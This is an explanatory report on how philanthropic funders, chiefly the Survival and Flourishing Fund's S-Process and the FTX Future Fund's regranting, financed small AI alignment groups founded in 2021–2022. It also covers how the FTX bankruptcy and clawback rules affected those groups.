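# Grant funding and the fates of small AI alignment groups founded in 2021 and 2022

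## The groups, their funders and how a small group runs on grants

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and how to tell whether they do. It ranges from mathematical theory to experiments on language models. Many people in the field expect future systems to be so powerful that a serious failure could be permanent.

Dozens of small groups began working on AI alignment in 2021 and 2022. Most relied on grants from Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the FTX Future Fund. In November 2022, the FTX Future Fund collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange that funded it, and Open Philanthropy paused most of its new grants in the area. Some of the groups later grew, while others closed, joined larger organizations or moved to different work.

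The money available explains much of why these groups were founded when they were. The four funders all had links to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to give where a dollar does the most good. Many of its donors are longtermist, meaning concerned above all with humanity's long-run future, including the risks AI poses to it. 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) put the funds committed to the movement at around $46 billion, after growth of about 37% a year since 2015. Donors were giving away only about $420 million a year, or about 1% of the total. *Is effective altruism growing?* argued that high returns on assets and the creation of FTX had left the movement with more money than people ready to use it. In *Effective altruism and the current funding situation* (May 2022), the philosopher Will MacAskill, a co-founder of the movement, responded by calling for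 "judicious ambition" in new projects. By then the FTX Future Fund had opened, planning to give at least $100 million and possibly $1 billion in its first year, according to Kahn's *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (2022). Progress in AI probably also encouraged new groups, since language models such as GPT-3, from 2020, gave small teams something to experiment on.

The effect shows up in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which lists technical AI safety organisations with their founding years. Of its 69 entries, 23 date from 2021 or 2022, compared with 16 from all earlier years. Only one of the 23 has a closing year, but the list is a poor guide to survival. It was compiled in 2025 by finding organisations with an AI search tool and then visiting their websites, a method likely to miss groups that had already disappeared.

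### Which groups belong to the cohort

The cohort consists of groups that began between January 2021 and December 2022, aimed to do alignment research or support it directly, and ran mainly on philanthropic money. For each condition, some groups are hard to classify.

Published founding dates are not always reliable. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* dates both SaferAI, a French non-profit, and the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague to 2023. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) recommended $425,000 for the Prague group in the first half of 2022, and its *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) include $214,000 for SaferAI in the second half. Since a group must exist to receive grants, this report uses the earlier date for both groups and includes them.

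Direct support means things that researchers need in order to work. It includes MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, and Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley. The count excludes governance and advocacy groups, even those that shared the same funding, such as the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which won $381,000 in the same round as the Prague group. A group's original purpose determines whether it is included, because otherwise the count would omit every group that later turned from research to policy, and those are among the most interesting cases.

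The money condition excludes Anthropic and Conjecture, two companies from these years that work on alignment, because investors funded them. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, an essay last updated in January 2025, lists over $7 billion for Anthropic and $25 million for Conjecture. A company can still qualify if its early money came from donors with the same aims as the grant funders, and so can a named programme with its own budget inside a company or a university. A university laboratory qualifies only if donors cover most of its costs, which outsiders often cannot determine.

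### Four outcomes

Each group in the cohort has one of four outcomes as of late 2026. A group survived if it is still active with the same purpose, pivoted if it is active with a different main purpose, merged if another body absorbed it, and closed if it no longer operates.

A renamed group counts once, under one outcome. For example, the Fund for Alignment Research is now FAR.AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list from late 2022 shows a $524,000 grant to the group under its old name, though the payee was already "FAR AI, Inc."

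Spin-offs are harder to classify. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a cohort group from 2021, and became a separate organisation in 2023. This report covers METR under its parent because it separated after the 2021–2022 window, and a separate entry would count its early work twice. The parent's outcome depends on whether it carried on with its original purpose itself.

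A group has merged if a team or programme moves as a unit to another organisation and continues there. It has closed if its staff take jobs elsewhere one at a time, even if several end up in the same laboratory. A group that only changes the charity handling its money has neither merged nor closed.

A charity can outlive its main project. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is an example, though it was founded in 2000, too early for the cohort. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists it as a technical group that closed in 2024 and as a non-technical advocacy group that began that year, although it is one continuous charity. By the definitions above, it pivoted, but it would have counted as closed if only a registration and a bank account had remained.

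### How a small group runs on grants

The terms of a grant matter to a small group almost as much as the amount. A group can spend a general support grant on any of its work, including salaries, rent, computing time, or a new line of research after an old one fails. A project grant pays only for the project named in it. Every grant on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's two lists for 2022 was for general support.

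Many new groups also could not receive charitable grants directly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) made its grants to existing charities and directed projects without a host institution to a sister programme. A young group could use a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers grants on its behalf, usually for a fee. The fund's lists show the receiving charity in a separate column. In the first half of 2022, $582,000 for the Language Model Safety Fund went to the Players Philanthropy Fund, $599,000 for the AI safety group Nonlinear went to Rethink Charity USA, and the Prague group's grant went to a Czech association called Epistea. Sponsorship saves months of paperwork, but it leaves the group's money in the sponsor's account. It also makes groups hard to trace, because a search of charity registers may turn up only the sponsor.

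Runway is the number of months a group can keep operating on the money it already holds:

runway in months = money held ÷ monthly spending

A hypothetical group that costs $900,000 a year spends $75,000 a month. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* suggests, as a rule of thumb drawn from two non-profits' tax returns, that an employee costs about twice his or her salary, so this budget would cover four or five people on $100,000 each. With $450,000 in the bank, the group has six months of runway. If it applies for a grant today and the decision takes five months, it will have $75,000 left when the answer comes, enough for one month. A refusal at that point would leave almost no time to apply elsewhere, and a careful director would have warned the staff well before then.

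The group's position is worse if some of the money can only be spent on a specific project. Suppose that $150,000 of the $450,000 is a grant for a prize competition. The remaining $300,000 covers four months, so the group runs out of money for salaries before the decision arrives.

Promised money does not count towards runway either. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, had a $5 million grant, payable in instalments, from another of the Bankman-Fried charities. Kahn reported that ProPublica had received the first instalment by the time FTX failed, and that the charity put the payments due in April 2023 and April 2024 on hold.

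Real waits in 2022 were often shorter than five months, but still long enough to strain a group's finances. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2022) set a deadline of 30 August and aimed to distribute the money by the end of November. Groups that applied by 23 August could ask for a speculation grant, a quick advance counted against the final grant, and the fund expected to pay most of these by 11 October. If the invented group had applied on 23 August with $450,000, it would have had a little over $200,000 left at the end of November, enough for less than three months. An advance in October would have made the wait much less risky.

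### The four funders in 2022

Open Philanthropy is a foundation that mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. *Longtermist Funders* lists it under its newer name, Coefficient Giving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, started in 2019, distributes money mostly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It uses the S-Process, which simulates how several advisers would each spend the money. The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations from individuals and larger funders and specialises in small grants, many to individual researchers. The FTX Future Fund gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange for about nine months, until the exchange went bankrupt.

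The estimates below come from the funders' published grant lists.

| Funder | Main source of money | Estimated AI safety giving, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | about $73 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | about $7 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | individual donors and Open Philanthropy | about $5 million |
| FTX Future Fund | FTX and its founders | about $20 million to June, or $32 million to August |

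Open Philanthropy accounts for 60% to 70% of the total, depending on which FTX figure one uses. It also supplied about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money that year, which makes its actual share larger still. A group with grants from both therefore had less diverse funding than it might have thought. These figures are for money awarded, and Open Philanthropy often commits several years' money at once, so one year's awards can differ a good deal from what its recipients had to spend.

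Readers can check the estimate for the Survival and Flourishing Fund against its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, which reports that the fund's two rounds in 2022 distributed $8.063 million and $10 million across all causes. Ten grants on the fund's lists are plainly for work on AI risk, totaling about $6.7 million.

The same check isn't possible for the FTX Future Fund, because its public records show what it awarded but not what it paid. Kahn reported that it had awarded $160 million across all causes by 1 September 2022, but its public totals include a $7.5 million grant to the research publisher Our World in Data, whose trustees turned it down after their own checks. When the fund's staff resigned in November, they expected it to default on many commitments, Fortune (2022) reported. Groups that had already been paid could also lose the money, because a bankrupt estate can recover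 recent payments, a process called clawback. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* dates this risk from 11 August, three months before the bankruptcy, and its $32 million figure excludes everything after 1 August. That figure could be too high, if some earlier awards went unpaid, or too low, if some later recipients kept their money. The lower figure of $20 million covers only February to June.

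### From January 2021 to the end of 2023

- **2021.** Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center and MATS begin work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes about $19.4 million across all causes. At the end of the year the Long-Term Future Fund receives two large grants from institutional funders, and its chair expects to depend on such funders from then on (Bergal, in *Long-Term Future Fund December 2021 grant recommendations*).
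- **February 2022.** The FTX Future Fund opens.
- **30 August 2022.** Applications close for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's second round of the year.
- **10 and 11 November 2022.** The Future Fund's staff resign, and FTX files for bankruptcy the next day.
- **November 2022.** Open Philanthropy pauses most new longtermist grants. *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* warns many applicants of a wait of "a month or so".
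- **30 January 2023.** The pause ends, with a higher funding bar, the lowest expected value for money at which a funder will still make a grant (Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*).
- **October 2023.** The Long-Term Future Fund is short by roughly $450,000 a month, according to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*.
- **End of 2023.** The Survival and Flourishing Fund's two rounds for the year come to about $42 million across all causes, more than double the total for 2022.

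The timing was bad for a group that lost FTX money on 11 November 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's deadline had passed ten weeks earlier, and Open Philanthropy was about to stop considering most new requests. Of the four funders, that left the Long-Term Future Fund, whose typical grant for AI safety was about $25,000, enough to cover ten days of spending by the hypothetical group above.

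*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that in 2023 Open Philanthropy gave $46 million to AI safety, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $30 million and the Long-Term Future Fund gave $4.3 million. The total was about $80 million, compared with $85 million from the same three funders in 2022. Jaan Tallinn's money had offset most of the fall in Open Philanthropy's giving, but nobody had replaced FTX. Much of the new money came late for a group that had six months of runway in November 2022, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund made half of its 2023 grants in the second half of the year.

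## The Survival and Flourishing Fund: advisers whose choices are simulated

Jaan Tallinn supplied nearly all the money that the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed from 2021 to 2025, but he left most of the grant decisions to others. For each round, he appoints a panel of advisers, whom the fund calls recommenders, and a computer program simulates how each would spend a share of his money.

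The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls itself a "virtual fund" because it organises applications and evaluations while donors make the grants. It began with about $2 million that Tallinn had given to another charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Andrew Critch, a mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley, set up the fund with Tallinn's support and helped design its method, the S-Process.

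### From applications to grants

Five recommenders took part in the first round of 2022, and six in each of the rounds before and after it. Much of the public detail about their work comes from a long account of the late 2021 round by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who was a recommender in it. Mowshowitz wrote that Tallinn picked candidates he thought suitable, then chose among them partly at random, aiming for a variety of views and a mix of new and returning recommenders.

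Each recommender reads the applications and draws a marginal value function for each group. This is a curve showing how much good the recommender thinks the next dollar would do, given what the group has already received in the round. In 2021 three settings fixed the curve: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how the line bends in between. If the line is straight, the value of the next dollar is

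v(x) = v₀ × (1 − x ÷ L)

where x is the money received so far, v₀ is the value of the first dollar and L is the last useful dollar. For example, if L is $400,000 and the group has received $100,000, its next dollar is worth three-quarters as much as its first.

The recommenders then discuss their views. In late 2021 they held several long meetings, with software that highlighted their disagreements, and kept revising their curves until a final deadline. A recommender with a conflict of interest could answer questions about a group but couldn't fund it.

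The donor also draws a curve for each recommender, showing how much he values letting that recommender direct the next dollar. The program then hands out the money $1,000 at a time. Each $1,000 goes to the recommender whose next dollar the donor values most, then to the applicant whose next dollar that recommender values most. The program moves a little down both curves and repeats until the money runs out. Recommenders can also return money to the donor through an imaginary applicant named "hold". In late 2021 the most influential recommender directed about twice as much money as the least influential.

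The result is still only advice. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, donors could adjust the amounts at the end of each 2022 round and make grants the process hadn't endorsed.

### An example with two recommenders

Suppose a donor has $200,000 to give and trusts two recommenders, Ruth and Sam, equally. Three invented groups, Ash, Birch and Cedar, have applied. To keep the arithmetic short, the donor allocates the money in steps of $50,000, and each step lowers the receiving group's score with both recommenders by two points, to a minimum of zero.

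| Group | Ruth's first score | Sam's first score | Average | Grant under the S-Process | Grant by average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 10 | 0 | 5 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Birch | 7 | 7 | 7 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Cedar | 1 | 8 | 4.5 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

Ruth gives the first $50,000 to Ash, and her score for Ash falls to 8. Sam gives the next $50,000 to Cedar, and his score for Cedar falls to 6. Ruth still prefers Ash at 8 to Birch at 7, so she gives Ash another $50,000. Sam now prefers Birch at 7 to Cedar at 6, so he gives Birch the last $50,000. Ash receives the most money, although Sam thought it worthless and both recommenders thought well of Birch.

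With average scores, Birch gets the first $50,000 and its score falls to 5, the same as Ash's. Each of them gets one of the next two steps, which leaves Ash at 4 and Birch at 3. Cedar, at 4.5, gets the last step. Birch now has twice as much as Ash.

The donor's trust also affects the outcome. If he let Sam direct three of the four steps, Ash would get only $50,000 and Cedar would get $100,000. Persuasion can have the same effect, though less obviously. If Sam convinces Ruth that Ash deserves only a 6, she starts with Birch. Sam then no longer needs to pay for Birch, so he uses both of his steps on Cedar.

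Each recommender therefore gains when someone else pays for a group they both like, and so has a reason to understate their own interest in it. Mowshowitz saw many chances to do this but believed he and his colleagues had mostly avoided it.

### Grants that one recommender wants and another opposes

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) says that its grants don't represent the panel's average opinion, because the system is designed to generally favour projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund.

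There is a good argument for this in alignment research, where experts disagree about which approaches have any chance of working. Averaging the advisers' views would favour groups that nobody strongly objects to. One reader of Mowshowitz's account argued that people who expect to lose should make more varied bets, but that most group decisions reduce variety.

The main objection is that the simulation can't distinguish a useless project from a harmful one. Sam's zero for Ash could mean either, and Ash gets Ruth's money in both cases. Mowshowitz suggested letting recommenders enter negative scores that their colleagues could see, and first funding the groups that most recommenders would fund if each were choosing alone.

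The AI Objectives Institute, a group in the cohort, shows the problem. It compares the failures of markets and regulators with those of misaligned AI, and it won $485,000 in late 2021. Mowshowitz thought its work was harmful because he believed it wanted to use AI to enforce a political agenda. A co-founder replied that the group was trying hard to avoid such an agenda, and that its first publications had probably put too much weight on the failures of markets. Mowshowitz agreed to talk but thought they had other disagreements.

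At the start of that round, any recommender could keep a grant off the public list by objecting to it, though the grant would still be paid. The recommenders unanimously gave up this power because not objecting to a grant would have seemed like endorsing it, and they preferred to publish everything.

For 2022, the fund marked a grant with an asterisk for each recommender who publicly disendorsed it, which warned readers but didn't reduce the grant. The list for the first half of the year (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2022) has one asterisk, beside a $100,000 grant to the Earth Law Center, and the list for the second half has none.

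### What helped applicants in 2021

Mowshowitz thought that the 2021 panel had almost too much money. Any one recommender alone would have returned a substantial part of it, and the six came close to spending it all only by combining their lists. Applicants therefore had to meet a standard more than outcompete each other. A group passed if it looked competent, worked on a familiar cause and gave nobody a reason to worry about harm or scandal. It helped to know the recommenders or their friends, because the panel had little time and relied heavily on existing impressions. Some groups won six- or seven-figure grants after very little investigation.

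A group that passed could get more by asking for more, and the formula for a straight curve explains why. Suppose the money runs out when the group's next dollar is worth a fraction f of its first. The group then receives

x = L × (1 − f)

If f is one half, a group that could use $200,000 gets $100,000, but it gets $200,000 if it persuades the recommender that it could use $400,000. Recommenders could adjust the curve to correct for this, but Mowshowitz thought they had not done nearly enough.

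He also said that groups were under pressure to spend, because a record of raising and spending money helped them raise more. A group that saved its grant risked getting less next time. This was a poor incentive for the young alignment groups, since savings would keep them running if a funder failed. The panel told a few recipients that they needn't hurry to spend.

This is the view of one round from one critic of effective altruism, who thought the movement had captured much of the fund's giving. He also praised the other recommenders' honesty and effort, and he stayed involved. The fund's grant list shows a $200,000 gift to him in 2024, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists him as a recommender again.

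The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a grant recipient that plans food supplies for global catastrophes, disputed the criticism that it had miscalculated the probability of nuclear war. It later lowered its estimate anyway, and Mowshowitz added a postscript to his account.

Oliver Habryka, who helped build the S-Process and sat on the same panel, made a different complaint in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*. He said he was generally proud of the work but thought the fund's small management team had been risk averse and opinionated about which grants it allowed.

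### Speculation grants

A round takes months, so the fund also gives budgets to individuals, known as speculators, who can approve advances quickly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, last updated in February 2025, sets out the arithmetic. If a group has received an advance of Y and the next round recommends Z, the further payment is

max(0, Z − Y)

so the group ends up with whichever sum is larger. In the first half of 2022, the Language Model Safety Fund had an advance of $340,000 and a recommendation of $582,000, which left $242,000 to come. The Foresight Institute had an advance of $80,000 but a recommendation of only $15,000. It kept the advance and got nothing more.

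A speculator's future budget depends on how the next panel values their grants. In the fund's own example, a speculator named Alice has $200,000 and approves a $50,000 grant, leaving $150,000. The grant's value, later calculated from the panel's curves, is $33,000 relative to the best dollar in the round. Tallinn has decided to multiply all such values by three, so Alice's budget grows by $99,000 to $249,000. She directs this money but never receives any herself. She can support a group that the panel is likely to reject, but she will probably have less to give next time.

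The scheme began with about $4 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. It had grown to about $10 million and 20 speculators when the fund published *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source*, after receiving many emails from organisations seeking fast money. By February 2025 it had about 40 speculators and $20 million.

In the second round of 2022, the Survival and Flourishing Fund let each speculator approve at most $200,000 for an applicant, and late applicants couldn't get an advance. The published list shows no advance for any of the three cohort groups that won money in that round.

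The advance, called a speculation grant, has since become a way to screen applicants as well. For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund guaranteed consideration only to applicants who had received one. More than 95% of the applications that earlier panels evaluated had received a speculation grant.

### Grants to the cohort

Groups in the cohort received nine grants from the three rounds between late 2021 and late 2022. The last column adds up each group's later grants on the fund's full list, including matching pledges, which the fund introduced in 2025 and which a group receives only if it raises money elsewhere.

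| Group | Round | Grant | Later grants, 2023–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Objectives Institute | Late 2021 | $485,000 | $1,342,000 |
| Redwood Research | Early 2022 | $1,274,000 | $1,098,000 |
| Nonlinear | Early 2022 | $599,000 | none listed |
| Language Model Safety Fund | Early 2022 | $582,000 | none listed |
| Alignment of Complex Systems | Early 2022 | $425,000 | $2,408,000 |
| ALTER, an Israeli non-profit | Early 2022 | $400,000 | $105,000 |
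| Alignment Research Center | Late 2022 | $2,179,000 | $3,444,000 |
| Fund for Alignment Research (FAR.AI) | Late 2022 | $524,000 | $5,732,000 |
| SaferAI | Late 2022 | $214,000 | $406,000 |

Seven of the nine groups received further grants, but the size of a first grant poorly predicted the size of later ones. FAR.AI's later grants totaled almost eleven times its first, while ALTER's totaled about a quarter of its first. Nearly all of the Alignment Research Center's later money was for the evaluations team that became METR. Because the recommenders change between rounds and groups must reapply each time, recipients couldn't rely on the fund for steady income.

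The cohort's share of the money also varied, from about 5% in late 2021, when most of these groups were very new or didn't yet exist, to 38% in the first half of 2022 and 31% in the second. The largest grant in the late 2021 round, $1,417,000, went to the Long-Term Future Fund, so young researchers may have received some of Tallinn's money indirectly.

### Whether the fund shrank in late 2022

In its late 2022 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave more than the roughly $8 million it had estimated. The 28 grants on its published list add up to $9,549,000, while the fund puts the total at $10 million, about $2 million more than in the first half of the year. The two figures needn't match exactly, because the fund warned that some grants might fall through and that it might add others.

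The cohort did less well than the total suggests. Its groups received $2.9 million in late 2022, down from $3.3 million in the first half of the year. Three-quarters of the $2.9 million went to the Alignment Research Center, and FAR.AI and SaferAI shared the remaining $738,000. The larger increase came in the first round of 2023, when four groups from the table won a combined $7.9 million.

In late 2022 the fund gave more than it had estimated, but not necessarily because FTX had collapsed. It had also exceeded its estimates in both rounds of 2020, and it gave $21 million in the first round of 2023 after estimating $10 million. Its estimates have usually been too low, but a director deciding in November 2022 whether to keep staff could hardly have relied on the fund to exceed its estimate again.

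The yearly totals below cover all causes and come from the fund's announcements and grant list.

| Year | Total | Makeup |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $5.4 million | two rounds |
| 2021 | $19.4 million | two rounds |
| 2022 | $18.1 million | two rounds |
| 2023 | $42.3 million | two rounds, including $9.6 million that a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, organised |
| 2024 | $40.6 million | $24.0 million from two rounds and $16.6 million from a committee that makes grants without applications |
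| 2025 | $34.9 million | one round |

Giving was about 7% lower in 2022 than in 2021, but the whole drop came in the first half of the year, before FTX failed. The 2025 figure comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). About $29 million of that year's money went to work on AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

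The main round of 2026 was much larger than any before it. The fund had estimated $14 million to $28 million, but its final recommendations brought the expected total to $63.64 million. Three smaller rounds, for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, were due to add $2 million to $4 million each.

Much of the increase came from a second donor, Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune also funds Open Philanthropy. The published grants for the main round include about $29 million from him and $25 million from Tallinn, plus $9 million in Tallinn's matching pledges. In 2022, a group with grants from both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy had money from two separate fortunes, but in 2026 almost half of the money in the fund's main round came from the same fortune as Open Philanthropy's.

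## The FTX Future Fund: nine months of grants, then bankruptcy

The FTX Future Fund spent most of its short existence testing ways to give money away quickly. When it opened in February 2022, Nick Beckstead led its team of four, which also included Leopold Aschenbrenner, Will MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Sam Bankman-Fried funded it, with major contributions from his colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. The team's main goal for the year was to find funding methods that would still work with much larger sums.

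### Regrants, an open call and staff-led grants

The fund gave money in three ways: it let outside people choose grants, invited applications from the public, and had its own staff pick projects. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reported the results of the first four months. The figures are rounded, so the columns don't add up exactly.

| Method | Grants and investments | Total | Of which for AI |
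|---|---|---|---|
| Regrants | 168 | $31 million | 60, worth $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $26 million | 15, worth $5 million |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73 million | 1, worth $5 million |
| All | 262 | $132 million | 76, worth $20 million |

AI accounted for 29% of the grants but only 15% of the money. Most AI grants were small regrants. One $5 million regrant to the research company Ought made up almost half of the AI regrant total, and the other 59 averaged about $100,000.

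In regranting, a funder gives budgets to outside people, called regrantors, who choose the grants. The fund tried this with about 20 people in February and expanded it to more than 100 in April, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. A regrantor found a project, agreed a sum with the people running it and recommended the grant to the fund. According to the FTX Future Fund (2022), staff then checked mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and compliance with the rules for charities. They were less willing to approve money for organisations that effective altruist funders already supported, because they wanted to help start new projects.

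Staff usually approved a regrant within 72 hours, because they presumed that the regrantor was right and looked only for reasons to say no. They didn't have to rank the project against others or wait for a panel to meet. The fund approved one grant within 24 hours, in time for a law student to choose biosecurity research over a job offer from a law firm.

The fund paid regrantors according to how much they gave and how good their grants looked. It counted in their favour any project it later chose to support itself. By June more than half of the regrantors had made no grants, and some very active ones had spent their whole budgets and received more money to grant.

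A new alignment group therefore needed to convince only one person. One recommender's support can also be enough in the S-Process, but that recommender hears colleagues' objections before the money moves. The Future Fund relied on its staff to catch bad ideas, and it kept the regrantors' names secret. Readers of the June update disagreed about the secrecy. Ryan Carey thought a public list would make the system easy to game and help applicants find the one regrantor willing to fund a harmful project. Another reader agreed that publicity would be worse, but pointed out that secrecy encourages nepotism and weakens accountability, and that the open call had previously given outsiders another way to apply. The open call had closed by then, so a group that knew no regrantors had little chance of reaching the fund.

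The open call ran for three weeks, until 21 March, and brought in more than 1,700 applications. The fund accepted 69 of them, or 4%. First reviewers scored 20% of the applications at 6 out of 10 or higher, and the fund accepted 18% of those, or about 60, so applications with a lower first score rarely received a grant. Staff still spent much of their time debating borderline cases, and the call took them about twice as long as they had hoped.

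Beckstead and colleagues were most excited about regranting. It took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call, and most of the regrants were for projects the fund wouldn't otherwise have known about. Staff would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, without deferring to the regrantor. The other roughly $6 million depended on trusting the regrantor's judgement. The open call disappointed them because most of the interesting applications came from people already in effective altruism or already working on the same problems. One reader objected that three weeks was too short for an outsider with a full-time job to plan a new organisation, so the result was weak evidence of whether such founders existed.

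The fund formed these opinions of its own work after a few months, when most of the new projects had produced little. It planned a more systematic review of regranting for October, the month before it collapsed.

### Grants to the cohort

A copy of the fund's public grant list from July 2022 has 112 entries, of which five went to groups in the cohort.

| Group | Amount | Type | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
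| ALTER | $320,000 | open call or staff-led | links with academics who could work on AI safety, and policy on biological risk |
| ALTER | $200,000 | regrant | a mathematician's salary for 18 months to three years |
| Nonlinear | $250,000 | open call or staff-led | an audio library, and equipment and support staff for people working on social issues |
| AI Safety Support | $200,000 | open call or staff-led | general funding for coaching, events and research training |
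| Apart Research | $95,000 | regrant | starting the organisation |

All five are dated 27 July 2022, as is every other entry, including grants that the fund had described weeks earlier, so the date shows only that an award was public by then.

The five grants total $1,065,000, a small share of the fund's giving to the field. The table below sorts the entries on the list that were clearly for AI safety research or its direct support, and leaves out policy work and general infrastructure such as online forums.

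| Recipients | Entries | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Groups in the cohort | 5 | $1.1 million |
| Older organisations | 3 | $5.5 million |
| University researchers | 7 | $4.0 million |
| Prizes, competitions and short courses | 8 | $1.2 million |
| Individuals and small project teams | 10 | $1.1 million |

The older organisations are Ought, AI Safety Camp and AI Impacts. The largest university grant, $1.5 million, went to Lionel Levine's alignment work at Cornell. Prize funding included $250,000 for finding tasks that larger language models do worse on than smaller ones, and course funding included $490,000 for ML Safety Scholars, a nine-week summer programme. Much of this money helped people enter the field, but it paid for few of the new organisations that might employ them.

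However, the list is far from complete. It names 46 regrants worth about $14.5 million, but the fund had made 168 worth $31 million by mid-June. Two large payments to cohort groups are also missing. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports a payment of $1.25 million to the Alignment Research Center. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reports that FTX transferred at least $6.5 million in 2022 to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that began that year. The June figures include a staff-led AI grant of about $5 million that isn't on the list either, and it may have been part of the money for the Center for AI Safety.

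These two payments raise the cohort's known total from about $1.1 million to at least $8.8 million, almost three-quarters of which went to the Center for AI Safety. Its $6.5 million was more than twice what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave the whole cohort in late 2022.

*Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* also repeats a much larger figure from the New York Times, which reported that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. Of that, $500 million was for Anthropic, which was outside the cohort, leaving about $30 million for all the others.

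### The collapse

In early November 2022 the news site CoinDesk described a possible conflict of interest between FTX and Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, but FTX had already spent, invested, given away or promised much of the money. The Future Fund's whole team resigned on 10 November and, according to Longterm Wiki's *FTX Future Fund*, publicly questioned whether the fund's money had come from a legitimate source. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

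Witnesses at Bankman-Fried's 2023 trial testified that only Bankman-Fried, Ellison, Wang and Singh had known of the fraud. The Future Fund had named the same four people as its donors when it launched.

The effect of the collapse on a group depended on how far its grant had progressed. Groups that had already received their money could keep operating, but the bankrupt estate might demand it back. Groups with approved but unpaid grants could no longer expect the money, which immediately created a problem for any hiring based on it. Groups still talking to a regrantor lost only a possible grant, but they had often based their plans on getting it.

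The fund had not yet promised the largest sums to anyone. In June it expected to make about $25 million in further grants soon. It had also set aside more than $100 million for regrantors, who had spent only $31 million of it. They must have spent some of the remaining $70 million or so over the summer, but no recipient had a claim to the rest.

The amount the fund had promised but not paid is uncertain. Longterm Wiki puts undelivered commitments at about $160 million, which is almost certainly too high. That was also the fund's total for all awards by 1 September, and many recipients had certainly been paid.

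### How clawback works

American bankruptcy law allows clawback so that all creditors share what is left. The two relevant rules cover different periods.

The first concerns preferential payments, which repay one creditor shortly before a bankruptcy while others go unpaid. It normally reaches back 90 days. FTX and most of its companies filed on 11 November 2022, and counting back gives

11 November 2022 − 90 days = 13 August 2022

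Some FTX companies filed for bankruptcy on 14 November, according to Digital Money Box's *FTX Ramps Up Restitution Efforts, Subpoenas AI Firm CAIS Over $6.5M Investment*, so their window opens 90 days earlier, on 16 August. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* gives 11 August, which is three calendar months before 11 November.

The exact day matters less than it seems, because this rule covers the repayment of debts and most grants are gifts. The estate could perhaps use the rule to recover an instalment of a grant that FTX was already legally bound to pay.

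The more serious danger for charities was the rule on fraudulent transfers, which can apply even if the recipient did nothing wrong. The estate can recover a payment if the payer intended to cheat its creditors, or if the payer was insolvent and received less than fair value in return. A donor gets little or nothing back for a gift, so the second test was easy to meet if FTX was insolvent at the time.

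Federal law reaches back two years for these transfers, in this case to 11 November 2020, and state law often allows four. The Future Fund didn't open until February 2022, so every grant it paid, including those made before August, fell within the two-year window.

The estate listed six payments to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forums where much alignment research appears. They were dated 3 March, 8 July, 13 July, 18 August, 20 September and 3 October 2022. All six fall within the two years before the bankruptcy, but only the last three fall within the 90 days before it.

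A charity that had spent its grant on the agreed work couldn't rely on that alone as a defence. It had a few other arguments:

- **It gave fair value.** A recipient that acted in good faith can keep a payment to the extent that it gave the payer something of value in return. This might help a group that had done a specific job for FTX, but it is much harder to argue for a general donation.
- **It was paid through another charity.** The law gives extra protection to later recipients who took the money for value, in good faith and without knowing of the problem. The same difficulty remains, because the group would need to show that it gave value.
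- **FTX was solvent at the time.** This could help with older payments, though hardly with money from late 2022. It is also no answer if the estate can prove that FTX intended to cheat its creditors.

A 1998 law protects some gifts to charities, but only those from individuals who didn't mean to cheat their creditors. Critics of the current rules think it's unfair that a charity may have to return money it has already spent on its mission. The argument for the rules is that the charity at least got some of what it wanted from the money, while FTX's customers got nothing.

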